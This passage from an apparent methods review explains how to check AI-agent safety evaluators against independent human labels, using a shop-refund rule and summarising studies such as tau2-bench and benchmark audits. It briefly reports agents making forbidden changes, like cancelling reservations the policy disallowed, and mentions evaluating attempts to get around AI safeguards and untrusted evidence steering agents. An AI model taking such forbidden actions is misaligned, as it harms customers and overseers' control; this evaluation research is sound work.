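The solver also checked whether every rule can apply to something, and it found at least one input for each of the eight. At the shop, a rule against refunds with the status "rejected" would fail this check if the database recorded them as "declined". The solver then checked whether two rules can give contradictory verdicts on the same input. If one shop rule flags unapproved refunds above 500 dollars and another clears all refunds on recalled products, an unapproved 700-dollar refund on a recalled toaster satisfies both. The eight rules form 28 pairs. Three pairs cannot conflict because both rules give the same verdict, and the solver proved that the rules in each of the other 25 can never apply together.

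The enumeration found 476 inputs that no rule covers, and 384 of them concern topics outside the listed categories. Many of the others are questions about a sensitive topic, such as drugs, that neither ask for instructions nor mention study, history or fiction. The rules generally give no verdict on these questions, whether the model answers or refuses. An author could easily overlook such an ordinary case.

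Enumeration counts each possible input once, however common it is, so the 476 uncovered inputs, 9.3% of the total, don't show how often no rule would apply in practice. In the selected pool of 836 responses from which the researchers drew their training data, no rule applied to 7, or 0.8%. The rule for answers that neither refuse nor provide anything useful covers a quarter of all possible inputs but applied to only 2 responses, while the rule for useful answers on harmless topics covers 2.5% of the inputs and applied to 275.

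Both implementations also take as given the attributes that a language model supplies. The model disagreed with the most common answer from the panel of six raters about whether a prompt asks for step-by-step instructions on 43 of 182 prompts, and each time the model marked a request for steps where the raters did not. This attribute matters because a useful answer to a request for steps on a sensitive topic counts as "harmful compliance". The two programs would apply that rule identically to a wrong attribute, so the comparison would still show perfect agreement. The researchers did not measure how often such errors changed a final label.

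### Running the tests again after an edit

If the shop lowers its limit from 500 to 400 dollars, verdicts should change only for unapproved refunds above 400 and up to 500 dollars. Running the old and new versions on the same stored refunds shows whether any other verdicts changed. The refunds don't need labels, because the comparison is between two versions of the program. Madatha automates part of this with checks that run whenever someone changes the central collection of agent definitions.

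Zhu and Wang kept shortened records of claims that language models had written in 224 attempts, and later ran the records through a newer version of their software without calling the models again. The number of attempts that matched the expected result fell from 156 to 152. The models could not have caused the change, so it must have come from the software or from details lost in shortening the records. The drop is small, but without stored records Zhu and Wang could not have told a change in the evaluator from ordinary variation in the models.

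### Why 200 passes are not a sample of 200

If the shop drew 200 refunds at random from its traffic and the evaluator was right about all of them, the shop could conclude with 95% confidence that the evaluator's accuracy is above 98.5%. The bound is 0.05^(1/200), the accuracy at which 200 correct verdicts in a row would happen 5% of the time. This calculation doesn't apply to 200 authored cases, though people sometimes use it there, because those cases are not a random sample of anything and are usually not independent of one another.

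Zhu and Wang's 136 scenarios consist of eight tasks, such as creating an expense or deleting a record, with 17 variants of each. If the evaluator mishandled something specific to expenses, many of the 17 expense variants could fail together. Survey statisticians have a formula for the number of independent observations that such a clustered sample is worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of cases, m is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With n = 136, m = 17 and ρ = 0.5, the scenarios provide as much information as about 15 independent observations. With ρ = 1, they provide as much as 8, and the lower bound on accuracy after a perfect score is 69%, compared with about 98% if all 136 cases were independent. We can't estimate ρ from a perfect score, because the results do not vary. Even the 69% bound would be justified only if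 the eight tasks had been chosen at random from the tasks that matter, which is not how people write test cases. Zhu and Wang say their rates describe the complete set of scenarios, and they don't generalize beyond it.

Negi and Beshane give no confidence intervals for their 11 scenarios, because the set is "neither sampled from a population nor independently authored". They also tested 9,600 cases, generated by running the same templates with 20 random seeds at 480 cases each. The templates disguised secrets in eleven ways, and they had declared in advance that the redactor had no rule for six of them. The redactor neutralised 40% of the secrets overall. In a comparison with another tool, it neutralised 83% of disguised digit strings, such as card numbers, but only 15% of everything else. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on how many cases of each kind the templates produce, and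 running more seeds would make it more precise but not more representative.

Their test on computer-generated screenshots has a less obvious version of the problem. The redactor removed 889 of 968 secrets, or 91.8%, with a 95% interval of 89.9% to 93.4%. That interval would be right for 968 independent secrets, but these appeared on at most 480 screens, all from one generator. If secrets on the same screen tend to be missed together, the interval should be wider.

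One of Wang's experiments has 1,440 measurements, which repeat 144 authored inputs. In another, Matoi refused 35 attacks that reuse seven attack plans under different policies, and Wang warns against counting them as independent. Exhaustive tests have the same redundancy. None of the eight rules in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* uses the attribute that records whether an answer includes warnings, so the 5,120 inputs form 2,560 pairs that should receive identical verdicts.

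More cases are still useful if they test something new. It makes more sense to report which conditions, thresholds, malformed inputs and deliberate faults the cases cover than to give only the total.

### Wording the result

The shop could report its test like this:

> Version 3 of the evaluator returned the expected verdict on all 200 cases that the rule's authors wrote and labelled. The cases cover each condition and both sides of the 500-dollar limit, and 30 of them are malformed records. The cases are not a sample of our refunds, and nobody outside the team has checked the labels.

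An overclaim is shorter:

> The evaluator detects unsafe refunds with 100% accuracy (n = 200).

The rewording replaces "expected by the authors" with "unsafe", and "accuracy" suggests a comparison with what actually happened. Readers may use the "n = 200" to calculate a meaningless confidence interval. The rewording also omits the version number, although an edit to the code could make the result obsolete.

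Several of the 2026 papers avoid this well. Zhu and Wang call their main score "profile-disposition agreement", which is clumsy but hard to mistake for accuracy. Wang and colleagues say that their fixed test cases make some rules checkable by machine but are not "empirical validation". They also say that the cases test decisions, not whether a running platform would enforce them. Madatha's table lists the evidence for each claim beside a column headed "Not claimed". For the conformance tests, that column includes better results for developers who use the system.

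Madatha also keeps the tests separate from a study of how common the underlying problems are. He examined 10,008 public code repositories and found that about 10% of the configuration files he tracked had exact copies in other, independent repositories. He states that this study measures the need for controls and does not evaluate his system. A scanner that looks for 13 text patterns also found possible passwords or keys in 3.18% of the repositories. Madatha calls this a lower bound, but he acknowledges that some matches may be false alarms. Until somebody checks the matches by hand, 3.18% is only the share of repositories the scanner flagged, and the true prevalence could be higher or lower.

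## What has happened when people other than the rule authors labelled the cases?

In several studies from 2025 and 2026, people checked automatic verdicts or authors' labels. Agreement ranged from perfect to no better than chance, largely because the studies differed in the question people answered and the cases the researchers kept.

### Outsiders repeat the authors' labelling

An agent that has to email a contract to Alice may find her address in the company directory and a different address in a note from an unknown source. Only the directory is allowed to determine the recipient. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* split the context of 450 such tasks into pieces of evidence and labelled each piece separately for each decision the agent had to make, such as which tool to call or which address to use. A piece was "valid" if it came from a permitted source and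 supported the right choice, and "invalid" if it came from a source without permission and supported a competing choice. The other labels were "neutral" and "excluded".

Three external annotators with PhD-level training then relabelled a sample of 300 packets, each containing one decision and eight pieces of evidence. Half the packets came from tasks the researchers had written, and the rest from tasks they adapted from two existing benchmarks. The annotators had the labelling guide but could not see the original labels, one another's answers or any model's results.

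All three labellers chose the same label for 67.1% of the pieces. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers, was 0.608. A majority vote settled all but six of the 2,400 labels, and the researchers decided the rest. The resulting consensus matched 78.9% of the original labels. Agreement was 83.6% on the tasks the researchers had written and 75.0% and 73.3% on the two adapted sets. This may be because people write clearer examples of their own categories than they find elsewhere.

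The rule authors matched the outsiders' consensus on 78.9% of the pieces, about as often as the outsiders matched each other. If all three outsiders agree on 67.1% of the pieces and exactly two agree on nearly all the rest, two outsiders agree about 78% of the time on average. A consensus should be somewhat easier to match than one person, because voting removes individual slips. Still, the other 21.1% should not be counted as the rule authors' mistakes. The researchers call the 78.9% descriptive and do not use it as an estimate of accuracy.

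They also repeated one of their analyses on the relabelled sample, using the consensus labels, and found the same overall pattern. An average over many labels can stay much the same even when a fifth of them are disputed, but an evaluator's score depends on each label.

### Ninety-eight matches out of 100

The best result for existing labels comes from *AgentPolicyForge*. Researchers at AWS built its test episodes from policies such as "Each transfer must not exceed $500". A language model proposed a label for each episode, a program checked the encoded rule, and a person reviewed the model's label. In a follow-up, one reviewer judged 100 of the finished episodes, half of them labelled as violations. The reviewer saw the policy, the request, the agent's calls and the relevant facts, but no labels or model judgments.

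The reviewer agreed with 98 of the 100 labels, giving a kappa of 0.96. The other two episodes were labelled as violations, but the reviewer considered them compliant. Allowing for the sample size, agreement on the full test set is probably between 93% and 99%. The reviewer could also mark a case as undecidable, but never did.

This is good evidence that people can label policies of this kind reliably. One call is enough to establish each violation, and the conditions concern facts such as amounts, dates and record numbers. The refund rule's 500-dollar limit is the same kind of condition, so outsiders would probably agree with the rule authors about which refunds exceed it.

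However, the researchers had already removed many of the cases most likely to cause disagreement. They started with 2,160 candidate episodes and kept 1,517 after strict checks, which required the program to reach a definite judgment. Human review and balancing the two classes reduced these to 1,374. When an episode failed the human review, the researchers discarded it instead of correcting its label.

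That second stage removed 143 episodes, some only to equalise the classes. Even if the follow-up reviewer would have disputed all 143 labels and 2% of the others, agreement across the 1,517 episodes would have been about 89%. There is no similar way to estimate agreement on the 643 episodes removed earlier.

The project's training data did not go through this human review, so it gives some idea of what filtering removes. The program could not decide 275 of the 3,311 records. On the remaining 3,036, the language model's label differed from the program's result 191 times, or about 6%. In 180 of those conflicts, the program found a violation and the model did not.

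Filtering out wrongly labelled cases could make the refund rule look perfect. In the earlier example, outside reviewers found 30 wrong labels among 200. If the shop discarded those 30 cases, its evaluator would agree with the reviewers on all 170 remaining cases but would still miss split refunds.

### Four ways to score a customer service agent

The two studies above compare labels with other labels. To test evaluators directly, Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, had people judge the same episodes that the evaluators had scored. The episodes came from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and shop customers. Im scored 2,160 of them in four ways:

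- The benchmark's own check compares the final database and required actions with answers specified in advance for each task.
- A language-model judge reads the conversation and answers pass or fail.
- The same judge also receives the policy document.
- A "boundary evaluator" applies a fixed rule. It fails an episode if the agent changed the database when the task called for no change, or made no change when the task called for one.

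Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 episodes. They read the policy, the conversation and the agent's changes to the database, but did not see the evaluators' verdicts or the benchmark's answers. They were not fully independent of the project, because Im had designed the study and the colleague, who had no part in the design, worked at the same company. Im chose the episodes to cover different patterns of disagreement among the evaluators, then weighted the results to represent all 2,160 episodes.

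The labellers answered three questions about each episode. The table shows how often each evaluator's pass or fail verdict matched the labellers' final answers, with a rule that always answers "yes" for comparison.

| | Was the request handled correctly? | Did the agent follow the policy? | Was the decision to change the database right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own check | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% |
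| Boundary evaluator | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% |
| Model judge | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% |
| Model judge with policy | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% |
| Always "yes" | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% |

The benchmark's own check did best on the first and third questions, but it disagreed with the labellers about nearly one request in five. It passed a request they considered mishandled in 7.0% of all episodes, and failed one they considered handled correctly in 11.2%.

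The model judge's errors were mostly too lenient. It passed mishandled requests in 39.9% of episodes and failed properly handled ones in 1.8%. Its errors were also repeatable, since it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged an episode twice.

Im emphasises 11 episodes in which the agent made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a reservation that the policy did not allow it to cancel. The boundary evaluator caught all 11, and the judge passed them all. The evaluator was bound to catch them, because Im counted an episode in this group only if the labellers judged the decision wrong and the agent had made a change the task did not call for, which is exactly what the evaluator checks for. The judge's failure is more informative because the group's definition did not guarantee it.

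The boundary evaluator did much worse on the full set of wrong decisions, catching 24 of 53, a sensitivity of about 44% after weighting. In 25 of the 29 misses, the agent had made a change when one was needed, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. The refund rule would similarly pass an approved refund sent to the wrong customer. The boundary evaluator also gave a fail to 6 of the 67 episodes in which the labellers thought the decision was right.

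A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, approved 6 of the 11 forbidden changes. When Im gave it the policy, it caught all 11, but it also rejected 40 of the 55 episodes that the labellers had approved on all three questions. The boundary evaluator rejected 2 of those 55.

### When the labellers disagree about the policy

None of the four evaluators beat the "always yes" rule on policy compliance. The labels were part of the problem. In the first round, Im and the colleague agreed on only 65.0% of episodes, with a kappa of 0.317. They then met, decided to judge compliance by the final state of each episode, and labelled all 120 again. Agreement rose to 74.2%, but kappa fell slightly, to 0.306, because both answered "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance from about 49% to about 63%.

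An evaluator that reproduced every one of one person's second-round answers would have matched the other person's answers only 74.2% of the time. The evaluators' scores of 60% to 67% on this question therefore reflect ambiguity about what the policy requires as well as evaluator errors.

The labellers met again to settle their remaining differences and decided 80 of the 360 labels that way. Im then repeated the comparison without those labels. The boundary evaluator's lead over the model judge went from 18 to 19 points on handling the request correctly and stayed at 13 on the decision to change the database. The benchmark's own check also kept its lead over the judge on both questions. The order changed on policy compliance, so Im does not rank the evaluators on that question. This test removes the meeting's influence, but it also keeps only the cases that were clear enough for two people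 to agree on independently.

The benchmark's tendency to fail good work also appears in AgentRewardBench, a 2025 study by Lù and colleagues that Im describes as the closest earlier work. The study compared 12 model judges and several benchmarks' rule-based evaluators with expert labels on 1,302 runs by agents using websites. The rule-based evaluators reported fewer successes than the experts did.

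### Did the agent check the calculator?

A rule can also be wrong about what an agent did, not only about whether it was safe. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that sometimes returned a wrong result. In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, and the agent carried on with 6 without repeating the calculation or mentioning the error. As defined, the researchers' rule for "verified" requires a repeated calculation, so it recorded no check. Another rule, also applied as defined, recorded that the agent had recovered from the error.

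One of the researchers first reviewed 90 hand-picked runs with the automatic labels visible. Later, two annotators labelled 40 randomly chosen runs without seeing those labels or the first reviewer's answers. The table shows how often each person agreed with the automatic label, excluding cases with no comparable answer.

| | Labels visible, chosen runs | Blind annotator A, random runs | Blind annotator B, random runs |
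|---|---|---|---|
| Was the final answer correct? | 67 of 67 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Did the agent recover from a wrong result? | 19 of 19 | 17 of 20 | 17 of 18 |
| Did the wrong result matter to the answer? | 18 of 18 | 18 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Did the agent check the calculator? | 67 of 81 | 31 of 40 | 27 of 40 |

Agreement was usually lower in the blind review, partly for reasons other than the hidden labels. Visible labels can sway a reviewer, and this reviewer confirmed all the automatic labels in one step for 67 of the 90 runs. The researchers had also revised the recovery rule after seeing some of the same runs, which raised the rules' agreement with the reviewer on whether the wrong result mattered from 14 of 18 cases to all 18. But the reviewer probably chose harder runs than a random sample would contain, which would have lowered agreement. The study cannot separate these effects.

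The question about checking had a low kappa in both reviews. In the first, kappa was 0.29 despite 83% raw agreement, because most runs contained no check. Twelve of the 14 disagreements occurred because the rule counts any repeated calculation as a check, even by an agent stuck in a loop. In the blind review, kappa with the rule was 0.28 for annotator A and −0.18, which is worse than chance, for annotator B. The annotators agreed with each other on 30 of 40 runs, a kappa of 0.29.

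Some of the apparent errors came from differences in definition. The researchers also tested a rule that flags silent corrections like the one from 5 to 6. It found an estimated 50% of them, judging by annotator A's labels. But in 8 of the 10 cases it missed, the agent had repeated the calculation, which the rule's definition explicitly excludes. Leaving out those 8 cases raises the estimate to 83%. A report on the refund rule should separate the refunds that the rule misjudges from those where its authors and the labellers would use different definitions.

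### Answer keys that depart from their own policy

Outsiders can also check labels against the policy the labels are supposed to follow. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) did this for nine public benchmarks by tracing answers to their sources, running the benchmarks' programs and testing their scorers. They did not use a panel of blind labellers, but anyone with the source documents can check many of their findings.

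The task in RuleArena Tax is to calculate how much tax a person owes. In one case, the form requires subtracting one line from another and entering zero if the result is negative. The result is −$1,090, and the program that produced the answer key kept the negative number. The key therefore lists a refund of $387, whereas someone following the form would calculate $703 owed and be marked wrong. Correcting this step changes 27 of the benchmark's 300 answers.

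Rerunning the calculation does not reveal this kind of mistake. In OpenExempt, a benchmark about property that debtors can protect from creditors, one answer caps protection for a car at $4,450 under a particular provision, but the final answer protects $8,200 of the same car under that provision. When Xiao and Cai reran the valuation code, it reproduced the published figures, including the inconsistent ones. They did not decide which amount was legally correct.

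A program can give the right answer for the wrong reasons. A reference program in DeonticBench, another legal benchmark, had to calculate tax exemptions of 2,000 dollars each for a woman and her dependent father. It counted the father twice and left out the woman, so the total was still the correct 4,000 dollars. A conformance test that checked only the final tax would pass this program.

Some of the benchmarks' checks were also too lenient. In WorkArena++, one task allows at most one hour between scheduled requests, but its checker allows up to 24 hours and accepted a test schedule with a two-hour gap. In one TheAgentCompany task, the agent must tell managers what their equipment will cost and whether their budgets will cover it. The checker gave full credit to test messages that gave the right costs but the wrong conclusions about the budgets.

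The largest effect on scores came from a coding error. LegalBench's scorer for a set of 96 tax questions deleted decimal points, which turned $259,487.13 into $25,948,713. Correcting the scorer raised the share of accepted answers by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models, though the answers and the key stayed the same. A conformance test that included one decimal amount could have caught the error.

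Other problems affected only a small share of the benchmark. PolicyGuardBench labels whether an agent's recorded actions break a policy. In its stricter test set, 143 of 11,545 records have the same input as another record but the opposite label. Any evaluator that always gives the same verdict on the same input must therefore disagree with at least 61 labels, or about 0.5%.

These findings can't show how common faulty answer keys are, because Xiao and Cai chose benchmarks whose materials they could inspect and looked for defects. They rejected one correction proposed during the audit because the original label was right.

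### A gate and its checker from the same policy

Yu and colleagues report that their gate reduced policy violations on tau2-bench. The share of the airline agent's changes to customer records that broke the policy fell from 66.3% (234 of 353) to 2.6% (3 of 116). In the retail tasks, the share of changes that broke the policy fell from 30.8% (188 of 611) to 6.9% (40 of 582).

An automated checker counted these violations by comparing the changes with a reference version of the policy's clauses. The gate's rules came from the same policy document. If the gate and the checker encode a clause the same way, the gate refuses exactly the calls the checker would count, so violations of that clause must fall to zero. The large drop is therefore strong evidence that the gate enforces its rules on a live agent, which is harder than matching 200 written cases, but much weaker evidence that the rules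 identify harmful actions.

The result also depends on how people read the policy. A more permissive reading of the clause on user confirmation lowered the airline agent's violation rate without the gate from 66.3% to 36.8%, although the agent's behaviour was the same. The improvement was then 14-fold instead of 26-fold.

tau2-bench's own scoring is better evidence, because it compares the outcome with what the task required and does not use the gate's rules. With the gate, the airline agent became significantly more likely to complete a task successfully on every attempt, whether it made two, three or four attempts. The number of changes that followed the policy fell only slightly, from 119 without the gate to 113 with it.

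With a second agent, Llama-3.3-70B, the violation rate fell from 86.9% to 7.1% and task success improved. But the total number of changes fell from 413 to 28, and the number that followed the policy fell from 54 to 26. The violation rate doesn't show that permitted changes fell by about half, so the counts matter too. Some of the lost changes may have been unnecessary, since many airline tasks call for a refusal.

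To estimate the gate's precision, independent reviewers need to read the refused calls and judge whether each was unsafe. Reviewers can also find rules that are too broad. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their rule for the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" covers more than the sentence does. In a replay like the one that exposed their faulty telecom rule, another rule would have refused five of the six calls to one tool in runs that the benchmark had passed, mainly because the gate accepts each user confirmation only once. They point out that a call in a successful run may still have been improper, so a person has to check each one.

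However, reviewing refusals alone cannot measure the gate's sensitivity, because the refusals don't include the harmful calls it allowed. The reviewers would also need a sample of the calls it allowed.

### Is there a typical gap?

These results can't sensibly be averaged because they measure different things. The 78.9% refers to labels on pieces of evidence, the 98% to filtered episodes with clear rules, and the 81.8% to whether a simulated customer's request was handled correctly. RuleArena's 27 wrong answers out of 300 are a count of one known error. The studies also selected their cases in different ways, and some labellers had helped design what they were checking.

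Agreement was generally highest on questions with a definite answer, such as whether a sum was correct or a transfer exceeded its limit. It was much lower on whether an agent had checked its work or followed a long policy, where the labellers also disagreed with one another. For the refund rule, this suggests that outsiders would accept most of the authors' labels about amounts and recorded approvals, but would probably dispute more of them if asked whether the refund was unsafe.

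None of the six studies above drew its cases from a deployed system's ordinary traffic, and none measured harm to real people. They mostly measured compliance, correct task completion or particular behaviours. The choice of studies could also make mistakes look rarer or more common than they are. Researchers who arrange an outside review may be more careful than most, while auditors may choose benchmarks where they expect to find mistakes.

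The shop therefore can't subtract a standard allowance for author error from its 100% agreement, because the gap between the authors' labels and independent ones could be under 2 percentage points or over 20 for its rule.

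## Who should label the cases, by what standard, and what may they see?

The shop can find the gap for its own rule only by having other people label refunds. Suppose it hires two outside accountants. The rule's authors give them a definition ("unsafe means large and unapproved"), a set of cases and a spreadsheet with the evaluator's verdict in one column. The accountants are outsiders, but their labels will mostly repeat the rule. Independence has several parts, and each removes a different error:

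| Task to take away from the rule's authors | Error this removes | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the labelling standard | Labels repeat the rule's idea of danger | "Unsafe" means "above 500 dollars without approval" |
| Choosing the cases | The set covers only the dangers the authors thought of | No case contains a split refund |
| Labelling | Authors read their intentions into unclear cases | "We meant to allow those" |
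| Deciding what labellers see | Labels drift towards the verdicts | A reviewer marks a flagged refund unsafe to be cautious |
| Settling disputes | Close calls go the evaluator's way | An author has the deciding vote |

Most studies meet only some of these conditions. Im's two labellers, for example, could not see the evaluators' verdicts, but one of them had designed the study.

The way people build cases can also reveal the answers. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) examined benchmarks in which a question is safe or unsafe depending on the accompanying picture. In one, the unsafe pictures tended to be larger. A rule that called a picture unsafe if its longer side exceeded 640 pixels got 82.3% of the labels right, matching or beating six of seven commercial AI models. Human labellers can pick up similar clues, for example if every violation in the shop's set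 is for a round amount. Refunds drawn at random from real traffic are less likely to contain such patterns.

### Breaking the policy and doing harm

Labels measure policy compliance if labellers judge whether the written policy allowed a refund, and safety if they judge whether the refund harmed anyone.

AuthorizationPairs, the benchmark in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, keeps an action fixed and changes the evidence that someone had permission for it. In one case, the policy allows a 75-dollar refund for an accepted return, made under an employee's authority to approve up to 100 dollars. If that authority had ended, the policy would forbid the refund, although the customer would still be owed the money.

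A harm standard has to be specific enough for two strangers to apply. The shop's could read:

> A refund decision is unsafe if it pays someone more than 20 dollars that the shop did not owe, or withholds more than 20 dollars that the shop owed. The label is based on what is known 60 days later.

This wording doesn't depend on the 500-dollar limit or on approvals, so it can expose mistakes in both. It leaves out refunds that were reckless but turned out well. If the shop cares about those, it needs a separate question about risk.

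### The case for judging by the policy

The policy standard has advantages. Anyone can check a decision against a text, whereas judging harm may require facts that nobody has. A company may also object to outside reviewers replacing its policy with their own views.

O'Herlihy and Català (2026), in *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, make a stronger argument based on content moderation at Reddit, where they work. Moderation rules are often deliberately broad, so removing a post and leaving it up can both be defensible. Human moderators pick one, using context and habit. Scoring a program against their choices will therefore count some defensible decisions as errors.

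A language model checked a moderation model's decisions against the written rules. It classed each decision as clearly supported by a rule, plausibly supported by the rules, or unsupported. In a sample of 19,899 decisions that included many contested posts, the moderation model disagreed with human moderators 6,760 times. The checker found support in the rules for the moderation model's decision in 5,449 of those disagreements, or 80.6%.

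O'Herlihy and Català report a gap of 33 percentage points in this sample between the share of decisions that had support (87.3%) and the score against the human labels (54.3%). The score is an F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity and does not count posts that both the model and the moderators left up. Raw agreement, calculated from the same counts, is 66%, which still leaves a large gap of about 21 points.

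They also tested rule wording by checking 37,286 decisions from one community three times, first with only the rules' headings, then with short descriptions added, then with the full text and its exceptions. The share of decisions for which the rules could also have supported the opposite choice fell from 18.2% to 8.8% and then to 7.4%. This is persuasive evidence that some disagreement comes from vague rules and that clearer wording can reduce it.

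The argument is a good reason not to treat one moderator's choice as the only right answer, but a weaker reason to measure only policy support. For example, a 450-dollar refund to a fraudster is defensible under the shop's rule. Where the rules support both answers, a standard that accepts either cannot distinguish a careful evaluator from one that answers at random.

The checker saw each proposed decision, which may have biased it towards justifying that decision. O'Herlihy and Català offer four replies to the worry that their scores reflect the checker's preferences. Only one reply involves human judgment. For it, 121 people rated 30 cases, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the checker's. Another reply is that a checker biased towards the moderation model would have given that model's decisions low scores, but such a bias would produce high scores, which is what they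 found.

### Two answers and an "undetermined" option

The shop does not have to choose between the standards. Labellers can answer both questions about every refund, and the combinations point to different repairs:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the policy | The evaluator should flag it | The policy may be too strict |
| Follows the policy | The policy has a gap | The evaluator should pass it |

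For each question, labellers also need an "undetermined" option and a space for the reason. The shop can rewrite a policy that supports two readings, but it needs better records if the existing ones don't show whether the customer returned the goods. If labellers have to answer yes or no in these cases, they will be recording guesses that look like facts.

Undetermined cases should stay in the results, because a single sensitivity figure would hide the uncertainty they create. In the earlier table of 1,000 refunds, the evaluator flagged 30 of the 40 unsafe ones, a sensitivity of 75%. Suppose that labellers could not decide about 20 of the 960 refunds counted as safe, and that the evaluator had flagged 5 of those 20. Prevalence would then be between 4% and 6%. Sensitivity would be 78% (35/45) if the 5 flagged refunds were unsafe and the other 15 safe, and 55% (30/55) if the 5 were safe and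 the 15 unsafe.

### What the labellers should see

Labellers should not see the verdict, the rule behind it, the authors' expected answer or each other's labels. Hiding the verdict takes some care if the evaluator was running as a gate, because a refused payment in the record reveals it. Episodes recorded while the evaluator was only logging don't have this problem.

Labellers should also see more than the evaluator does. The dental studies showed that hiding a program's output does not help much when people have only the same X-ray the program used. At the shop, the extra evidence could include the delivery record, later complaints and any card payment that the bank reversed.

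Knowing the outcome makes it easier to judge harm but harder to judge conduct fairly, because a decision can look careless once it has gone wrong. If the shop asks about risk, labellers should answer that question first, using only what was known at the time, and lock the answer. They can then see the outcome and judge harm. They should see the policy only after that, because they may otherwise adopt its 500-dollar limit as their idea of a harmful refund.

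### Reviews with the program's answer in view

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) record in unusual detail how labels change once the verdict is visible, in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*. They studied teams of AI agents that store claims in a shared memory. A separate model answered questions from that memory, and a rule sorted its short answers into five categories: the false value, the true value, both, no answer, and something else.

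One of the researchers labelled 120 answers without seeing the rule's categories and agreed with the rule on 76 (0.633). The researcher then reviewed the 44 disagreements, this time seeing the rule's category for each, and agreement rose to 101 of 120 (0.842).

Correcting a labelling mistake accounts for 24 of the net gain of 25, so visibility alone does not explain this rise. In 24 of the 44 disagreements, the model answered only "unknown", but the researcher had labelled these cases by the value stored in the memory instead of by the model's answer.

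A second person labelled all 120 answers blind and agreed with the rule on 80.8% of them. This person agreed with the first researcher's labels on 80.0% before the review and 95.8% after it, so the review seems to have improved the labels. But 80.8% is the better estimate of how well the rule matches a careful reader, because the second person never saw the rule's labels.

Li and colleagues describe another review with a less reassuring result. A language model had judged whether each of 120 sentences asserted a false claim, a true claim or neither. The same researcher labelled the sentences without seeing the model's labels and agreed with it on 104. The researcher then reviewed the 16 disagreements with both labels in view and changed nine of their own labels, eight of them to match the model, which raised agreement to 112.

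This time the second blind labeller agreed with the researcher's original labels on 115 sentences, but with the reviewed labels on only 112. The review had moved the researcher's labels towards the program's and away from the second labeller's. Without the second labeller, both reviews would have looked like corrections. Li and colleagues recommend using the blind figures in both cases.

### Why rechecking only the disagreements flatters the evaluator

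Even when reviewers can't see the verdict, the choice of which cases to review can bias the result. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) used an automated evaluator to decide whether attempts to get around AI models' safeguards had succeeded. Team members labelled 600 attempts by hand. They then relabelled every attempt on which the evaluator and the human had disagreed, without seeing the earlier answers, and settled the differences. The published error rates use the resulting labels.

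Relabelling blind was a good decision, but nobody rechecked the attempts that the evaluator and the human had both misjudged, so those misjudgments still count as correct.

The size of this effect depends on how many errors the evaluator and the labeller share. Suppose 100 of 1,000 refunds are unsafe. The evaluator misses 30 unsafe refunds and flags 50 safe ones, so its sensitivity is 70% and its accuracy is 92%. A human labeller mislabels 40 refunds. Twelve of these are unsafe refunds that the evaluator also missed, and the evaluator judged the other 28 correctly.

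The evaluator and the human labels disagree on 96 refunds. A perfect second review of those refunds corrects 28 wrong labels and confirms that the evaluator was wrong on the other 68. Because the review covers only disagreements, it corrects only the labeling errors that counted against the evaluator. The 12 unsafe refunds that both missed stay labeled as safe and count as correct passes. The evaluator's reported accuracy is 93.2%, and its reported sensitivity is 70/88, or about 80%.

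The shop can correct for this by relabelling a random sample of the agreements too. A sample of 300 from the 904 agreements in the example would contain about four of the shared misses. Multiplying that count by 904/300 gives an estimate of about 12 in total, though an estimate based on so few cases would be imprecise.

The relabeller also needs to see cases where the evaluator and the first person agreed, mixed in with the disagreements. A relabeller who knows that every case is a disagreement and can see the first person's yes-or-no answer can infer the evaluator's verdict.

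In the study by Timm and colleagues, the evaluator missed 23.6% of successful attempts and counted 2.3% of unsuccessful ones as successes. Both rates could be too low, because errors that the evaluator and the human labellers both made would not be counted. Two people independently labelled a fifth of the sample and sometimes disagreed (kappa 0.80), so human mistakes were not negligible.

### Two labellers with one guide

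Two labellers can agree almost perfectly because they are following the same instructions. Developers write security rules in plain language for the coding agent Claude Code, and *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) examines how many of these rules the product's built-in controls can enforce. The controls can enforce a rule such as "do not run this command", but not "never commit secrets", because they cannot read the contents of a commit.

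Two security practitioners labelled the same 180 passages blind. Both classed 115 as security rules, and for 111 of those they agreed on whether a control matched (kappa 0.89). But the estimated share of rules with a matching control depended heavily on the standard. It was 4.4% if the control had to cover the whole rule and 14.3% in one annotator's looser coding. Both practitioners used the same guide, so Yan interprets their agreement as evidence that other people could reproduce the labels, not as proof that the guide's standard is right.

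If the shop's guide defined unsafe refunds as unapproved payments above 500 dollars, two careful clerks would agree on nearly every case, but both would pass refunds split into smaller payments, and hiring a third clerk would not help. The shop could instead ask an experienced fraud investigator to judge some of the refunds without the guide, or have two people write separate guides from the same definition of harm. If the results differ greatly, the shop should report both sets.

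### Agreement when unsafe cases are rare

Kappa between two labellers depends on prevalence, just as it did between the evaluator and the labels. Suppose that two people each recognise 90% of unsafe refunds and 97% of safe ones, and make their mistakes independently. Only the share of unsafe refunds changes:

| Unsafe refunds | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Agreement on "unsafe" | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
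| 50% | 88% | 0.76 | 87% | 0.76 |
| 4% | 94% | 0.48 | 51% | 0.93 |
| 1% | 94% | 0.20 | 23% | 0.94 |

Agreement on "unsafe" is 2a/(2a + d), where a is the number of refunds that both people call unsafe and d is the number on which they disagree. It is the probability that the other person will confirm an "unsafe" label.

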